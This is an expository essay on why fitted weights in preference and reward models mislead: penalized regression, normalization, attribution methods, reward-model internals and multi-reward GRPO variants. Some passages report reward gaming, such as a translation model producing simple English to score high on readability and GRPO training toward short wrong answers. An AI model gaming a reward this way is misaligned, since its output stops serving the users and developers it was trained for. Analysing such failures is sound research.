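The data are the same in every row. The first two rates even contradict the judge's first choice, which requires a rate of at least 200 words per point. A strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where the fit mostly adds up how far the preferred answers were ahead on each attribute. The preferred answers were a point ahead in correctness once and a point behind once, which cancels out, but they were 300 words longer in total.

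Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem, because with choices this consistent, a logistic fit again has no finite best weights. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that gradient descent then makes the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. For weights of a given overall size, this direction makes the preferred option's smallest lead as large as possible.

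If the team had only the judge's first choice, this direction would be the difference between the two answers, which is one point of correctness and minus two hundred words. The weights would be in the ratio 1 to −2. The team might conclude that the judge dislikes length, but the judge has only chosen one answer that was both shorter and more correct.

Soudry and colleagues also cite a result that an extremely small lasso penalty gives a different direction from an extremely small ridge penalty. For the judge's first choice, the lasso would put all the weight on length if the team measures length in hundreds of words, and all of it on correctness if the team measures length in thousands. Soudry and colleagues add that the direction also changes with some optimizers, including Adam, which is widely used to train neural networks.

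A fitted point can also be right by luck. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) points out that if the difference between two options happens to line up with the true weights, then after one choice the average of the weights still compatible with it points in exactly the right direction, even though half of all directions remain compatible.

Developers often stop training early instead of adding a penalty, and this has a similar effect. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) cites a result for linear regression that stopping at time T gives at most 1.69 times the prediction risk of ridge with a penalty of 1/T. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a broad class of problems that includes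 logistic regression, the directions of the early-stopped and penalized solutions differ by at most 45 degrees. That limit is loose for anyone reading the weights, because with two attributes, equal weights are 45 degrees away from putting all the weight on one.

### Rare faults

Penalties also distort weights when there is plenty of data overall but little about one attribute. Suppose an expert checks 1,000 answers for three faults and gives one demerit per fault. Half of the answers are unclear, 5% lack a source and 1% contain dangerous advice. The faults are uncorrelated and the expert makes no errors, so every true weight is 1.

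Larsson and Wallin derive what a penalized regression returns in such cases. If a fault occurs in a share p of n answers, its variance is v = p(1 − p), and for a positive true weight w the fitted weights are

ridge: nvw / (nv + λ₂)

lasso: (nvw − λ₁) / (nv), or zero if this is negative

The table uses a ridge penalty of 100 and a lasso penalty of 20, and the elastic net combines the two. All weights are in demerits per fault.

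| Fit | Unclear (50%) | No source (5%) | Dangerous (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Lasso | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Elastic net | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Ridge, standardized faults | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Lasso, standardized faults | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Elastic net, standardized faults | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Without standardization, dangerous advice appears unimportant, although the expert treats it the same as the other faults. It occurs in only ten answers, so ignoring it adds about 5 to the misfit, while giving it its true weight would add 20 to the lasso penalty or 50 to the ridge penalty. Even if dangerous advice were worth two demerits, the lasso would give it a weight of zero.

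Standardizing the faults before the fit makes the ridge weights equal but only partly corrects the lasso and the elastic net. Larsson and Wallin show that dividing each fault by its variance instead of its standard deviation corrects the lasso. Here, that makes all three weights 0.98. No such rescaling works for the elastic net, but giving each fault a separate penalty proportional to its variance does. With the same penalties, every weight is then 0.89.

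These corrections make the estimates noisier when the ratings contain errors, and the lasso then selects more attributes that have no effect. They help only if the team converts the weights back to demerits per fault. On the standardized scale, the ridge weights are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.09, so a reader will again think that dangerous advice hardly matters.

The effect persists when attributes are correlated and ratings are noisy, as they are in real data. In one of Larsson and Wallin's simulations, with 500 observations and 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, the lasso without rescaling consistently gave a weight of zero to an attribute that was present in 99% of cases and had a true weight of 1. An attribute that is almost always present has the same problem as one that is almost always absent. The glmnet package standardizes attributes by default, while scikit-learn's documentation recommends leaving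 yes-or-no attributes unscaled when most of the values are zero.

### The same data under two normalizations

Larsson and Wallin fitted the lasso to four real datasets after standardizing the attributes, and again after dividing each attribute by its largest absolute value. They chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data left out of the fit. The table shows the weights under both scalings for the five attributes with the largest weights in the standardized fit. All weights are converted back to the original units.

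| Dataset | Weights after standardizing | Weights after dividing by the largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | −0.63, −1.4, 0.27, −0.99, 2.8 | −0.68, −0.78, 0, −0.34, 3.1 |
| Income in census data | 0.54, 0.33, −0.39, 0.31, 0.18 | 0.54, 0.52, −0.51, 0.32, 0.23 |
| Activity of drug compounds | 0.17, 0.069, 0.028, 0.071, 0.029 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Categories of web pages | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.4, 1.7 | 0, 0.78, 0.63, 0.08, 0 |

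In the drug data, all five leading attributes disappear. That dataset has 60 attributes but only 186 compounds, and most of its yes-or-no attributes are very unbalanced, so trouble is likely. The census data are just as unbalanced but have 1,605 observations, and the two fits mostly agree there.

Prediction error won't always reveal the problem. In a separate test on electricity demand, Larsson and Wallin got a low error with almost any scaling of the yes-or-no attributes, although the error on the drug data depended strongly on the scaling.

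They also turned the 13 attributes of the Boston data into yes-or-no attributes and compared the order in which the attributes entered the lasso with the size of their unpenalized weights. The rank correlation was 0.73 after dividing by the variance, 0.57 after standardizing and 0.50 with min–max scaling. Order of entry is a popular measure of importance, but even the highest correlation was far from perfect.

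### Duplicates and zeros

Suppose a team accidentally includes the same attribute twice, and its true weight is 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 predict equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. The ridge penalty is smallest for an even split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5, while 1² + 0² is 1. The lasso penalty is the same for every split without negative weights, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 + 0. The lasso solution is therefore not unique, as *Dual Lasso Selector* (2017) notes for highly correlated attributes, and the software may put all the weight on either copy.

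When attributes are near-duplicates, the lasso usually has a single solution, but *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) describes its choice among them as fairly arbitrary and sensitive to small changes in the training data. The elastic net avoids this problem. Zou and Hastie proved that it gives identical attributes equal weights, according to *A Component Lasso* (2013), and it keeps or drops correlated attributes together, according to *lassopack* (2019).

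An even split of weight between correlated attributes can come from the fitting method rather than the judge, just as a lopsided one can. *Random lasso* (2011) criticizes the ridge penalty for forcing the weights of highly correlated attributes together even when the true weights differ in size or sign. Suppose two standardized attributes have a correlation of 0.94, as correctness and helpfulness do in HelpSteer2, and only the first affects the ratings, with a weight of 1. With 1,000 noiseless ratings, ridge with a penalty of 100 gives weights of 0.66 and 0.29, while the lasso with a penalty of 20 gives 0.98 and 0, close to the true weights. Ridge does better when both attributes matter equally and the ratings are noisy, because the lasso may then drop one of them.

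A zero from the lasso therefore means that adding the attribute would not have reduced the misfit by enough to offset its penalty. The judge may ignore the attribute, but it may also be rare, measured in an unfavorable unit, or so similar to another attribute that including both would barely improve the fit. If a lasso drops helpfulness and keeps correctness, a developer would probably be wrong to conclude that the judge ignores helpfulness.

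### Why use a penalty at all

Penalties make weights harder to interpret, but they often improve prediction, sometimes by a lot. Wu and colleagues study logistic regression with more attributes than observations and with noisy choices. They prove that if training stops at a well-chosen time, the expected logistic loss on new data approaches the best possible value as the sample grows. If training continues indefinitely, that loss becomes infinite, because the growing weights push predicted probabilities toward 0 or 1, even when the predictions are wrong.

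For a broad class of these problems, a fit that reproduces every training choice needs exponentially many observations to predict new choices well, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. The stopping time in the proofs depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the proofs show what good tuning could achieve. A team can instead tune the stopping time or the penalty on held-out data.

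The improvement comes from accepting some bias to reduce noise. A weight of 0.09 on dangerous advice describes the expert poorly, but it hardly affects the average prediction error because the fault occurs in only 1% of answers. A developer may reasonably accept that weight when using the model to predict typical demerits, but not when training a language model against the fitted score.

### Making the weights readable

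One remedy is to use the penalty only to select attributes and then refit the selected ones without it. In the demerit example, this raises the lasso weights on unclear answers and missing sources from 0.92 and 0.58, both to 1. It doesn't restore dangerous advice, which the lasso removed. If attributes are correlated, the remaining ones also absorb part of the weight of the dropped ones. The usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow because they don't account for the selection, so it is better to select on one part of the data and refit on another.

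Resampling shows how much a weight depends on which examples happened to be in the data. The team draws many samples with replacement from its data and refits the model to each. If a lasso keeps correctness in half of the samples and helpfulness in the other half, the choice between them is arbitrary.

But resampling reveals instability, not bias. Suppose the expert's demerits also contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Refitting the unstandardized ridge model would then give dangerous advice a weight below 0.2 in nearly every sample, and this narrow spread would look reassuring even though the true weight is 1. An unpenalized fit has a standard error of about 0.32 for the same weight, so a typical 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. This interval is wider but much more informative, because it shows that the fault matters and that ten examples are too few to estimate its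 weight precisely.

The team can also report all the models that fit nearly as well as the best one. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after the Rashomon effect, in which many models explain the same data equally well. For logistic regression the set has no simple formula, but it is convex, and *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) approximates it with an ellipsoid and samples weights from it. Robust ordinal regression uses a closely related region that contains only models that reproduce every comparison.

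For example, the two attributes with a correlation of 0.94 might each have a true weight of 0.5, with random errors of standard deviation 1 in the ratings. Moving weight from one to the other raises the expected squared error by less than 1% as long as both weights stay between about 0.21 and 0.79, so the flat maximum extends over that range. Their sum is much better determined, because raising or lowering both weights together by more than about 0.05 each would exceed the same 1% limit. The team can therefore report that the pair has a combined weight of 0.9 to 1.1, but that the data do little to determine how it is divided.

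How much this changes a ranking of attributes depends on the dataset. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares importance rankings from the best decision tree with rankings from 10,000 good trees, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on one called "bank". Using the best 100 trees raised it to 0.89 on the diabetes dataset and 0.64 on "bank". Decision trees can be more erratic than additive objectives, so these figures may overstate the problem for fitted weights, but they suggest that rankings from even a modest number of good models are much more reliable than a ranking from one.

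The analyst still has to decide how much worse than the best model a model in the set may be, and a looser limit gives wider ranges. The set can also change with the data. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that this makes existing importance measures for such sets unstable, and it combines the sets with resampling to get more stable results. If correctness has a larger swing weight than length in nearly every good model from nearly every sample, the data support that order, though the weights can still reflect attributes that the team did not measure.

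## Attributing a reward model's score to its features

Resampling and sets of good models show how uncertain a weight is, but the weight still depends on the unit of its attribute. An analyst can avoid this by reporting attributions, which divide the score of one answer among its attributes. Attributions also work for neural networks that have no visible attribute weights. However, they depend on what the analyst compares the answer with, and they can poorly predict what would happen if an attribute changed.

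### Shapley attribution in a linear objective

Suppose an analyst has a reference population of answers in which attribute i has mean mᵢ. Before learning anything about a new answer, the analyst predicts the population's average score. The analyst then learns the answer's attributes one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the prediction. An attribute's average credit over all possible orders is its Shapley value, computed here for a single score instead of for R².

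If the objective is linear and the attributes are independent, the order makes no difference. The prediction contains wᵢmᵢ before the analyst learns xᵢ and wᵢxᵢ afterwards, while the other terms stay the same. The attribution is therefore

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)

and the attributions add up to the answer's score minus the average score. Changing an attribute's unit has no effect, because the changes in its weight and in its distance from the mean cancel out.

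Any attribution method with two properties gives the same formula, wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), for a linear objective. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines both properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the score minus the average score. It is *linear* if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each attribute, each attribute gets the attribution it would get in a model containing only its own function. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP uses Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

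In the running example, an answer with correctness 3 and 200 words scores 4.4. The table compares it with the first pool and with an invented pool of brief answers from a weaker model.

| Reference population | Mean correctness | Mean length | Average score | Attribution to correctness | Attribution to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | 3 | 500 | 5.6 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Brief answers | 2 | 150 | 3.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

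In the first pool, the answer scores below average only because it is short. Correctness gets an attribution of zero because the answer is exactly as correct as the average one, and would get zero even with a weight of 100. Among the brief answers, the same answer scores above average, mainly because it is more correct.

The reference population doesn't affect a comparison of two answers, because the difference between their attributions for each feature is the feature's weight times the difference between their levels. Compared with a rival that has correctness 2 and 500 words, the answer gains 1.2 from correctness and loses 1.2 from length. This suits reward models, because developers mostly use them to compare answers to the same prompt.

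Analysts often rank attributes by the average size of their attributions over a pool. For normally distributed attributes, this average is about 0.8 times the weight times the standard deviation, or 0.48 for correctness and 0.64 for length in the first pool. Standardized weights give the same ranking, so this ranking also changes with the pool.

### Breaking or keeping correlations

When attributes are correlated, the analyst has to decide whether learning one should change the prediction for another. Suppose correctness and length have a correlation of 0.5 in the first pool. If the analyst breaks the correlation, learning that the answer has 200 words leaves the guess for correctness at 3, and the formula above still holds.

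If the analyst keeps the correlation and assumes a straight-line relationship, the guess for correctness falls to 2.625, because short answers in this pool tend to be less correct. Learning that correctness is 3 then raises the predicted score by 0.45. Averaging over the two orders gives correctness +0.225 and length −1.425. Correctness now gets credit even at its average level, because the answer is unusually correct for its length.

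Keeping correlations can also give credit to an attribute that the formula ignores, as the Shapley shares of R² did. If the score were just 1.2 × correctness, length would still get −0.225 for this answer. It is therefore better to break correlations when finding out what a formula rewards, and to keep them when predicting which answers will score well.

Breaking correlations creates unrealistic combinations of features, such as a 20-word answer with the completeness of a 900-word one. This is a problem for nonlinear models such as neural networks, which may not have been trained on any similar input and may therefore give it a meaningless score.

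### Why attributions can mislead

For a linear objective, dividing an attribution by the attribute's distance from its mean recovers the weight, unless that distance is zero. This doesn't work for more flexible models. Suppose models A and B both add 0.004 to the score per word for answers of up to 800 words. From 800 to 900 words, the contribution of length falls to 0 in model A and rises to 7.6 in model B. Half of the reference answers have 100 words and half have 900.

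Both models give a 500-word answer 2.0 for its length. The average contribution of length among the reference answers is 0.2 in model A and 4.0 in model B, so the attributions are +1.8 and −2.0. Adding 100 words to the answer would raise its score by 0.4 in either model. The attributions correctly measure how the answer compares with the reference answers, but their signs don't show whether making it longer would raise or lower its score.

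Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any attribution and any model behavior near a given input, there is a model that has both. Someone who uses only a complete and linear attribution to judge whether a score rises or falls with an attribute is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The proof assumes that the class of possible models includes certain piecewise linear functions, which is true of reasonably large neural networks, and that the reference population extends beyond the neighborhood of the input.

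The theorem concerns the worst case, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients also did poorly on networks trained on real data. In tests on eight standard datasets of tables and images, they were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and no better at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did better on tables, but not on images. None of these networks was a reward model, but the argument doesn't depend on what the score means. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing scores to groups of features instead.

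Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times with the feature changed. This is easy when the feature is a number in a table, but much harder when it is the correctness of a written answer.

### The last layer of a reward model

Most neural reward models end in a linear objective. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and how a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. For a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 entries.

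None of these entries has a name, and their weights mean even less than those of a named attribute. Rescaling a named attribute such as length can change its weight, but not what it measures. In the final layer, one could replace the 4,096 features with 4,096 mixtures of them, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same scores.

Some developers add a separate linear output, or head, for each named attribute. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train two kinds of head on the same features. One learns a single score from choices, and the other learns attribute scores from HelpSteer2 ratings. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a high single score guarantees a minimum for the average attribute score. Correctness could still be low, because high scores on the other attributes could make up for it. The single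 score has no weights on the named attributes, since both heads take the unnamed features directly as input.

### Weights that change with the prompt

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does combine the named scores. Its reward model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, the gating layer, takes the prompt as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The weights are meant to make safety count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and much less when it asks for help with mathematics.

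ArmoRM therefore has no single set of weights. The trade-off rate between two ratings is the same for every answer to a given prompt, because the gating layer takes only the prompt as input. But the overall importance of safety in ArmoRM's score depends on which prompts an analyst averages over.

Even for a single prompt, a feature's weight in the score can differ from its gating weight. Most of the ratings were strongly correlated with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple λᵢ of the verbosity score from each rating i. They choose λᵢ so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity in the UltraFeedback dataset. Suppose the gating layer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and correctness a weight of 0.3, and their λ values are 0.5 and 0.2. Verbosity then has a weight of −(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) = −0.41 in the score, although its gating weight is zero. On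 data unlike UltraFeedback, this correction could be too large or too small.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6, so interpretable ratings need not reduce accuracy. Wang, Xiong and colleagues hope that a developer could find, for example, that 40% of a score was due to helpfulness and 60% to length, and then correct it. Defining those percentages would also require a reference population.

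### Finding attributes in the data

Naming attributes in advance requires ratings for each one. Luo and colleagues instead try to find attributes from people's choices between two responses. For about 550,000 pairs, they subtract the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as the weights of a separate reward model.

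Some of these models did especially well on particular attributes. With a small base model, direction 9 picked the preferred response in 96% of comparisons about humor, while an ordinary single-score model did so in 69%. But Luo and colleagues report the best of 100 directions for each attribute, and some attributes had little more than 80 examples, so the scores for the best directions are probably somewhat too high. Direction 9 was also among the best for user-friendliness, so "humor" would be a misleading name for it.

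The directions also describe how the responses vary, and contain little information about what people prefer. The analysis uses the product of each difference with itself, which stays the same when the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, because only the sign of the difference changes. So apart from a correction for the average difference, the directions would be the same if every judge had chosen the other response. Preferences enter mainly when someone picks the sign of each direction and combines several directions to suit a user.

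*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates these two steps. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a few active features, on the differences between text embeddings (numerical summaries) of two responses. The autoencoder learns 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a logistic fit then estimates the feature's weight while controlling for length. Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a black-box reward model's improvement over chance.

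Like other fitted weights, these can reflect something the fit leaves out. In one dataset, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues think annotators disliked these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The method also misses anything the embeddings don't contain. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the embeddings were unlikely to encode correctness.

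Movva and colleagues say that their features may not cause people's choices, but a reward model can learn them anyway. Refusals were strongly disfavored in data from Chatbot Arena, and a reward model trained on the data scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing scores 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, and a new model trained on the changed data scored 46.2%. This is good evidence that the feature affected what the model learned. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds similar features into the reward model, but sorts them into good and bad by their correlation with human preferences, which is weaker evidence of an effect.

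### Attribution and intervention inside the network

Researchers can also attribute a reward to parts of the network and then check the attribution by changing those parts. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, does this for ArmoRM and a single-score model called Skywork-Reward. Each model has 32 layers, each with an attention component and a feed-forward component. Each model's 64 components add their outputs to a running total that the final layer reads, so an analyst can calculate each component's direct contribution to the reward.

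To test a component, Nadaf replaces its output on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer, reruns the rest of the network and records how much the reward changes. The study used about 695 preference pairs for each model, but compared attributions with these interventions on only three pairs per model. The average rank correlation between the size of a component's attribution and the size of its effect was −0.256 for Skywork-Reward and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from −0.445 to 0.125.

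In one Skywork-Reward pair, the last feed-forward component had the largest attribution (5.6) but almost no effect, while the first feed-forward component had the largest effect (30.3). The large early effect makes sense because every later layer uses the output of the early ones, and attribution counts only a component's direct contribution. Nadaf explains the small late effects by redundancy, meaning that other components compensate for the change. This explanation is less convincing for the last component, since only a final normalization step follows it. The ArmoRM result is also harder to interpret because the library by default replaces ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights with the plain average of the 19 rating directions.

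The study used only three pairs per model, so the exact correlations are very uncertain. More importantly, the components are parts of a network, not attributes that a person could name, so the study does not test whether an attribution to correctness predicts the effect of changing correctness. In an additive objective, attributions always predict the effect of a change, because raising xᵢ by one unit raises both its attribution and the score by wᵢ. The study does show that attributions can add up correctly and still be a poor guide to what happens when one component changes.

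Nadaf also looked at six readable concepts, each represented by a direction inside the network. In Skywork-Reward, the concepts whose directions aligned most closely with the final weights also raised the reward most when Nadaf added them to the network's running total. That agreement may be partly automatic, since the final weights are applied to the same total. Each direction may also capture more than its named concept. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both raised the reward by similar amounts, so their directions probably share something else, such as more elaborate wording.

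### Rewriting the answer

A more direct test is to change an attribute in the text and score the answer again. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite answers along 15 attributes, making the preferred answer worse or the rejected one better. They counted how often each change reversed the reward model's preference.

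On a dataset about harmful requests, one of three reward models reacted most to changes in harmlessness and three related attributes. It was also the only one trained on that dataset, which suggests that the method detects real differences. But the results varied with the dataset as well as the model. A small change can also reverse a model's preference between two answers if their scores start close together, but not if they start far apart, so reversal rates don't measure a trade-off rate.

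In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) estimate the average change in reward when an attribute changes and everything else stays the same. Their main concern is that a language model asked to change one attribute usually changes others too. To correct for this, they rewrite each answer twice, once to change the attribute and once to change it back, and compare the two rewrites.

They tested this on film reviews, where starting with a vowel should not affect a reward model's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6, and a rewrite starting with a consonant scored −5.6 because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Comparing the original with this rewrite therefore makes the vowel appear to lower the score. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect.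 As they added more typos, the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, while those from single rewriting and from comparing averages became increasingly wrong.

Double rewriting gave much smaller effects for length on real reward models than simple comparisons did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known bias toward long answers may be mostly a product of those comparisons. This doesn't conflict with length having the largest fitted weight in the PRISM ratings, because those ratings came from people.

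Double rewriting gives the right average if the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the other attributes. *BiasReducer* (2026) also tries to remove the side effects of rewriting. For verbosity, it subtracts the effect of a matched control rewrite, and it separately models changes common to all rewrites.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses rewriting to train a language model to explain a reward model's preferences. An explanation passes if adding the named behavior to the lower-scoring answer raises its reward and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers its reward. Across three reward models, explanations built from Jiang and colleagues' attributes passed 19–23% of the time, and those from the trained explainer passed 38–48%. Training on rewriting results clearly helped, but most explanations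 still failed. A failure can mean the explanation was wrong or the rewrite changed something else. The test checks only the direction of each change, so a behavior with a tiny effect can pass.

Examples from He and colleagues show how hard it is to change one attribute of an answer without changing others. To make an answer about a model's accuracy sound better calibrated, one rewrite adds that there is "roughly 80–90% confidence" in the estimate. This also makes the answer longer and adds a factual claim that might be false.

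This problem is especially awkward for length, because any added words must have some content. In the earlier example of a missing attribute, the judge's true weights were 0.001 per word and 1.5 per point of worked-out reasoning. Adding 300 words of repetition would raise the score by 0.3, while adding 300 words of explanation with 0.6 points of reasoning would raise it by 1.2. Rewriting twice doesn't remove this difference, because the reasoning appears only in the longer version. A team that reports the effect of length should therefore also report the instruction it gave the rewriter and some of the rewritten answers.

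## Reward and rubric weights in training

When developers train a language model on an objective, a weight's effect also depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into changes to the model and how hard each attribute is to improve.

### How GRPO uses a reward

Many developers use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, typically between 4 and 16. Each answer receives several rewards, such as one for correctness and one for brevity, and the algorithm adds them up using the developer's weights:

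R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

It then turns each total into an advantage:

A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the advantages, because the numerator and denominator both grow tenfold. The ratio of two weights is still the rate at which the two attributes trade off between answers in the same group.

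Now suppose that only r₁ varies within a group. The other rewards are the same for every answer, so they drop out when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The standard deviation of R is w₁ times the standard deviation of r₁, and therefore

A = w₁(r₁ − mean of r₁) / (w₁ × standard deviation of r₁) = (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (standard deviation of r₁)

The weight cancels. In the running example, four answers that all have correctness 3 and have 200, 400, 600 and 800 words get advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. These are the same whether the weight on length is 0.004 or 0.00004. (Most implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so an extremely small weight does eventually lose its effect.)

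This matters most on problems that are too hard for the model. A developer might give brevity a weight of 0.01, intending it only to break ties between correct answers. But if every answer is wrong, correctness doesn't vary, and GRPO trains the model to write short wrong answers as strongly as if brevity were the only goal.

### Totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2)

*GDPO*, a 2026 NVIDIA paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues, describes a related loss of information. Suppose each prompt gets a group of two answers, scored on two equally weighted yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, although the difference between the answers is twice as large in the second.

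Their alternative, GDPO, standardizes each reward separately within the group, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results. The advantages are now ±0.71 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1.41 for totals of 0 and 2. A final step rescales all the advantages in a training batch together. If only one reward varies within a group, its weight no longer cancels, because the rescaling covers many groups.

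Liu and colleagues also describe three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. They write that GDPO does give one, but this must be a mistake, because the two sets of standardized rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero when weighted equally.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also separate the two cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. Without the division, the model never learned the format, while GRPO reached 76% correct formatting and GDPO 81%, averaged over five runs. The division may have helped GRPO because, whenever answers differed only in format, it gave the format reward a full-strength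 signal despite its small scale.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *BalCapRLa*, where they train models to caption images. For a given set of competing answers, the advantage GRPO gives an answer depends only on its total reward, not on which rewards make up that total. This seems to be what an additive objective is supposed to do, though they treat it as a defect. A developer who thinks that two answers with equal totals are not equally good should change the weights or the formula.

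### What each normalization makes a weight mean

Standardizing each reward within its group changes the trade-offs between answers. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, eight are correct and one is over a length limit, and that the two rewards have equal weights. GRPO gives the same advantage to a correct answer over the limit and a wrong answer within it. In GDPO, the wrong answer gets the higher advantage, because staying within the limit is worth about 2.1 times as much as being correct. The length reward counts for more because only one answer broke the limit, which makes that reward's standard deviation small.

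A GDPO weight is the value of one standard deviation within the group, so weights fitted to raw attributes can't be reused unchanged. In the running example, where the standard deviations within a prompt were 0.5 points and 100 words, GDPO weights of 1.2 and 0.004 would make one point of correctness offset 60,000 words instead of 300. The standardized weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would restore the rate of 300 words per point. On a prompt where the standard deviation of length is 400 words and that of correctness is unchanged, the same standardized weights would imply 1,200 words per point.

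*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed standardizing each reward separately, but without weights. It shows that GRPO's advantage mainly follows whichever reward varies most. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. In MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.71. Multiplying a reward by any positive number before standardization doesn't change the training signal, so a developer can't prioritize safety by multiplying its reward by 100. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment is a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and suggest adding weights after normalization, as GDPO does.

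The MO-GRPO translation experiment shows why the spread of a reward matters. It trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of the output was simple English, which the readability formula scored very highly. MO-GRPO reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. In a similar test with Chinese, 69% of GRPO's translations were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO.

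A large penalty for writing in the wrong language also reduced the Chinese figures, to 1.2% and 0.6%. In the Japanese task, dividing each reward by a fixed standard deviation from older data also prevented the problem. This is close to using fixed anchors and gives a weight the same meaning for every prompt, but Ichihara and colleagues warn that the right divisor varies between kinds of text.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted total and changes only the denominator of GRPO's advantage. The variance of a total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so one reward with a large scale can dominate that denominator. *CorrGRPO* replaces each covariance with a correlation, counting a reward that doesn't vary as zero. This multiplies every GRPO advantage within a group by the same positive number, so the trade-offs between answers stay the same. If only one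 reward varies, the correlations add up to 1 and its weight still affects the size of the advantage. But two answers get advantages of ±0.5 whether they differ on one reward, with totals of 0 and 1, or on two, with totals of 0 and 2.

| Algorithm | What it computes for each answer | If only one reward varies in a group | What a weight means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Total minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation | The weight cancels | A trade-off rate within the group |
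| MO-GRPO | Sum of standardized rewards | The weight cancels | Nothing, since weights always cancel |
| GDPO | Weighted sum of standardized rewards, rescaled over the batch | The weight remains | The value of one standard deviation within the group |
| CorrGRPO | Total minus its mean, divided by the root of the summed correlations | The weight remains | A trade-off rate, and also the strength of the signal |

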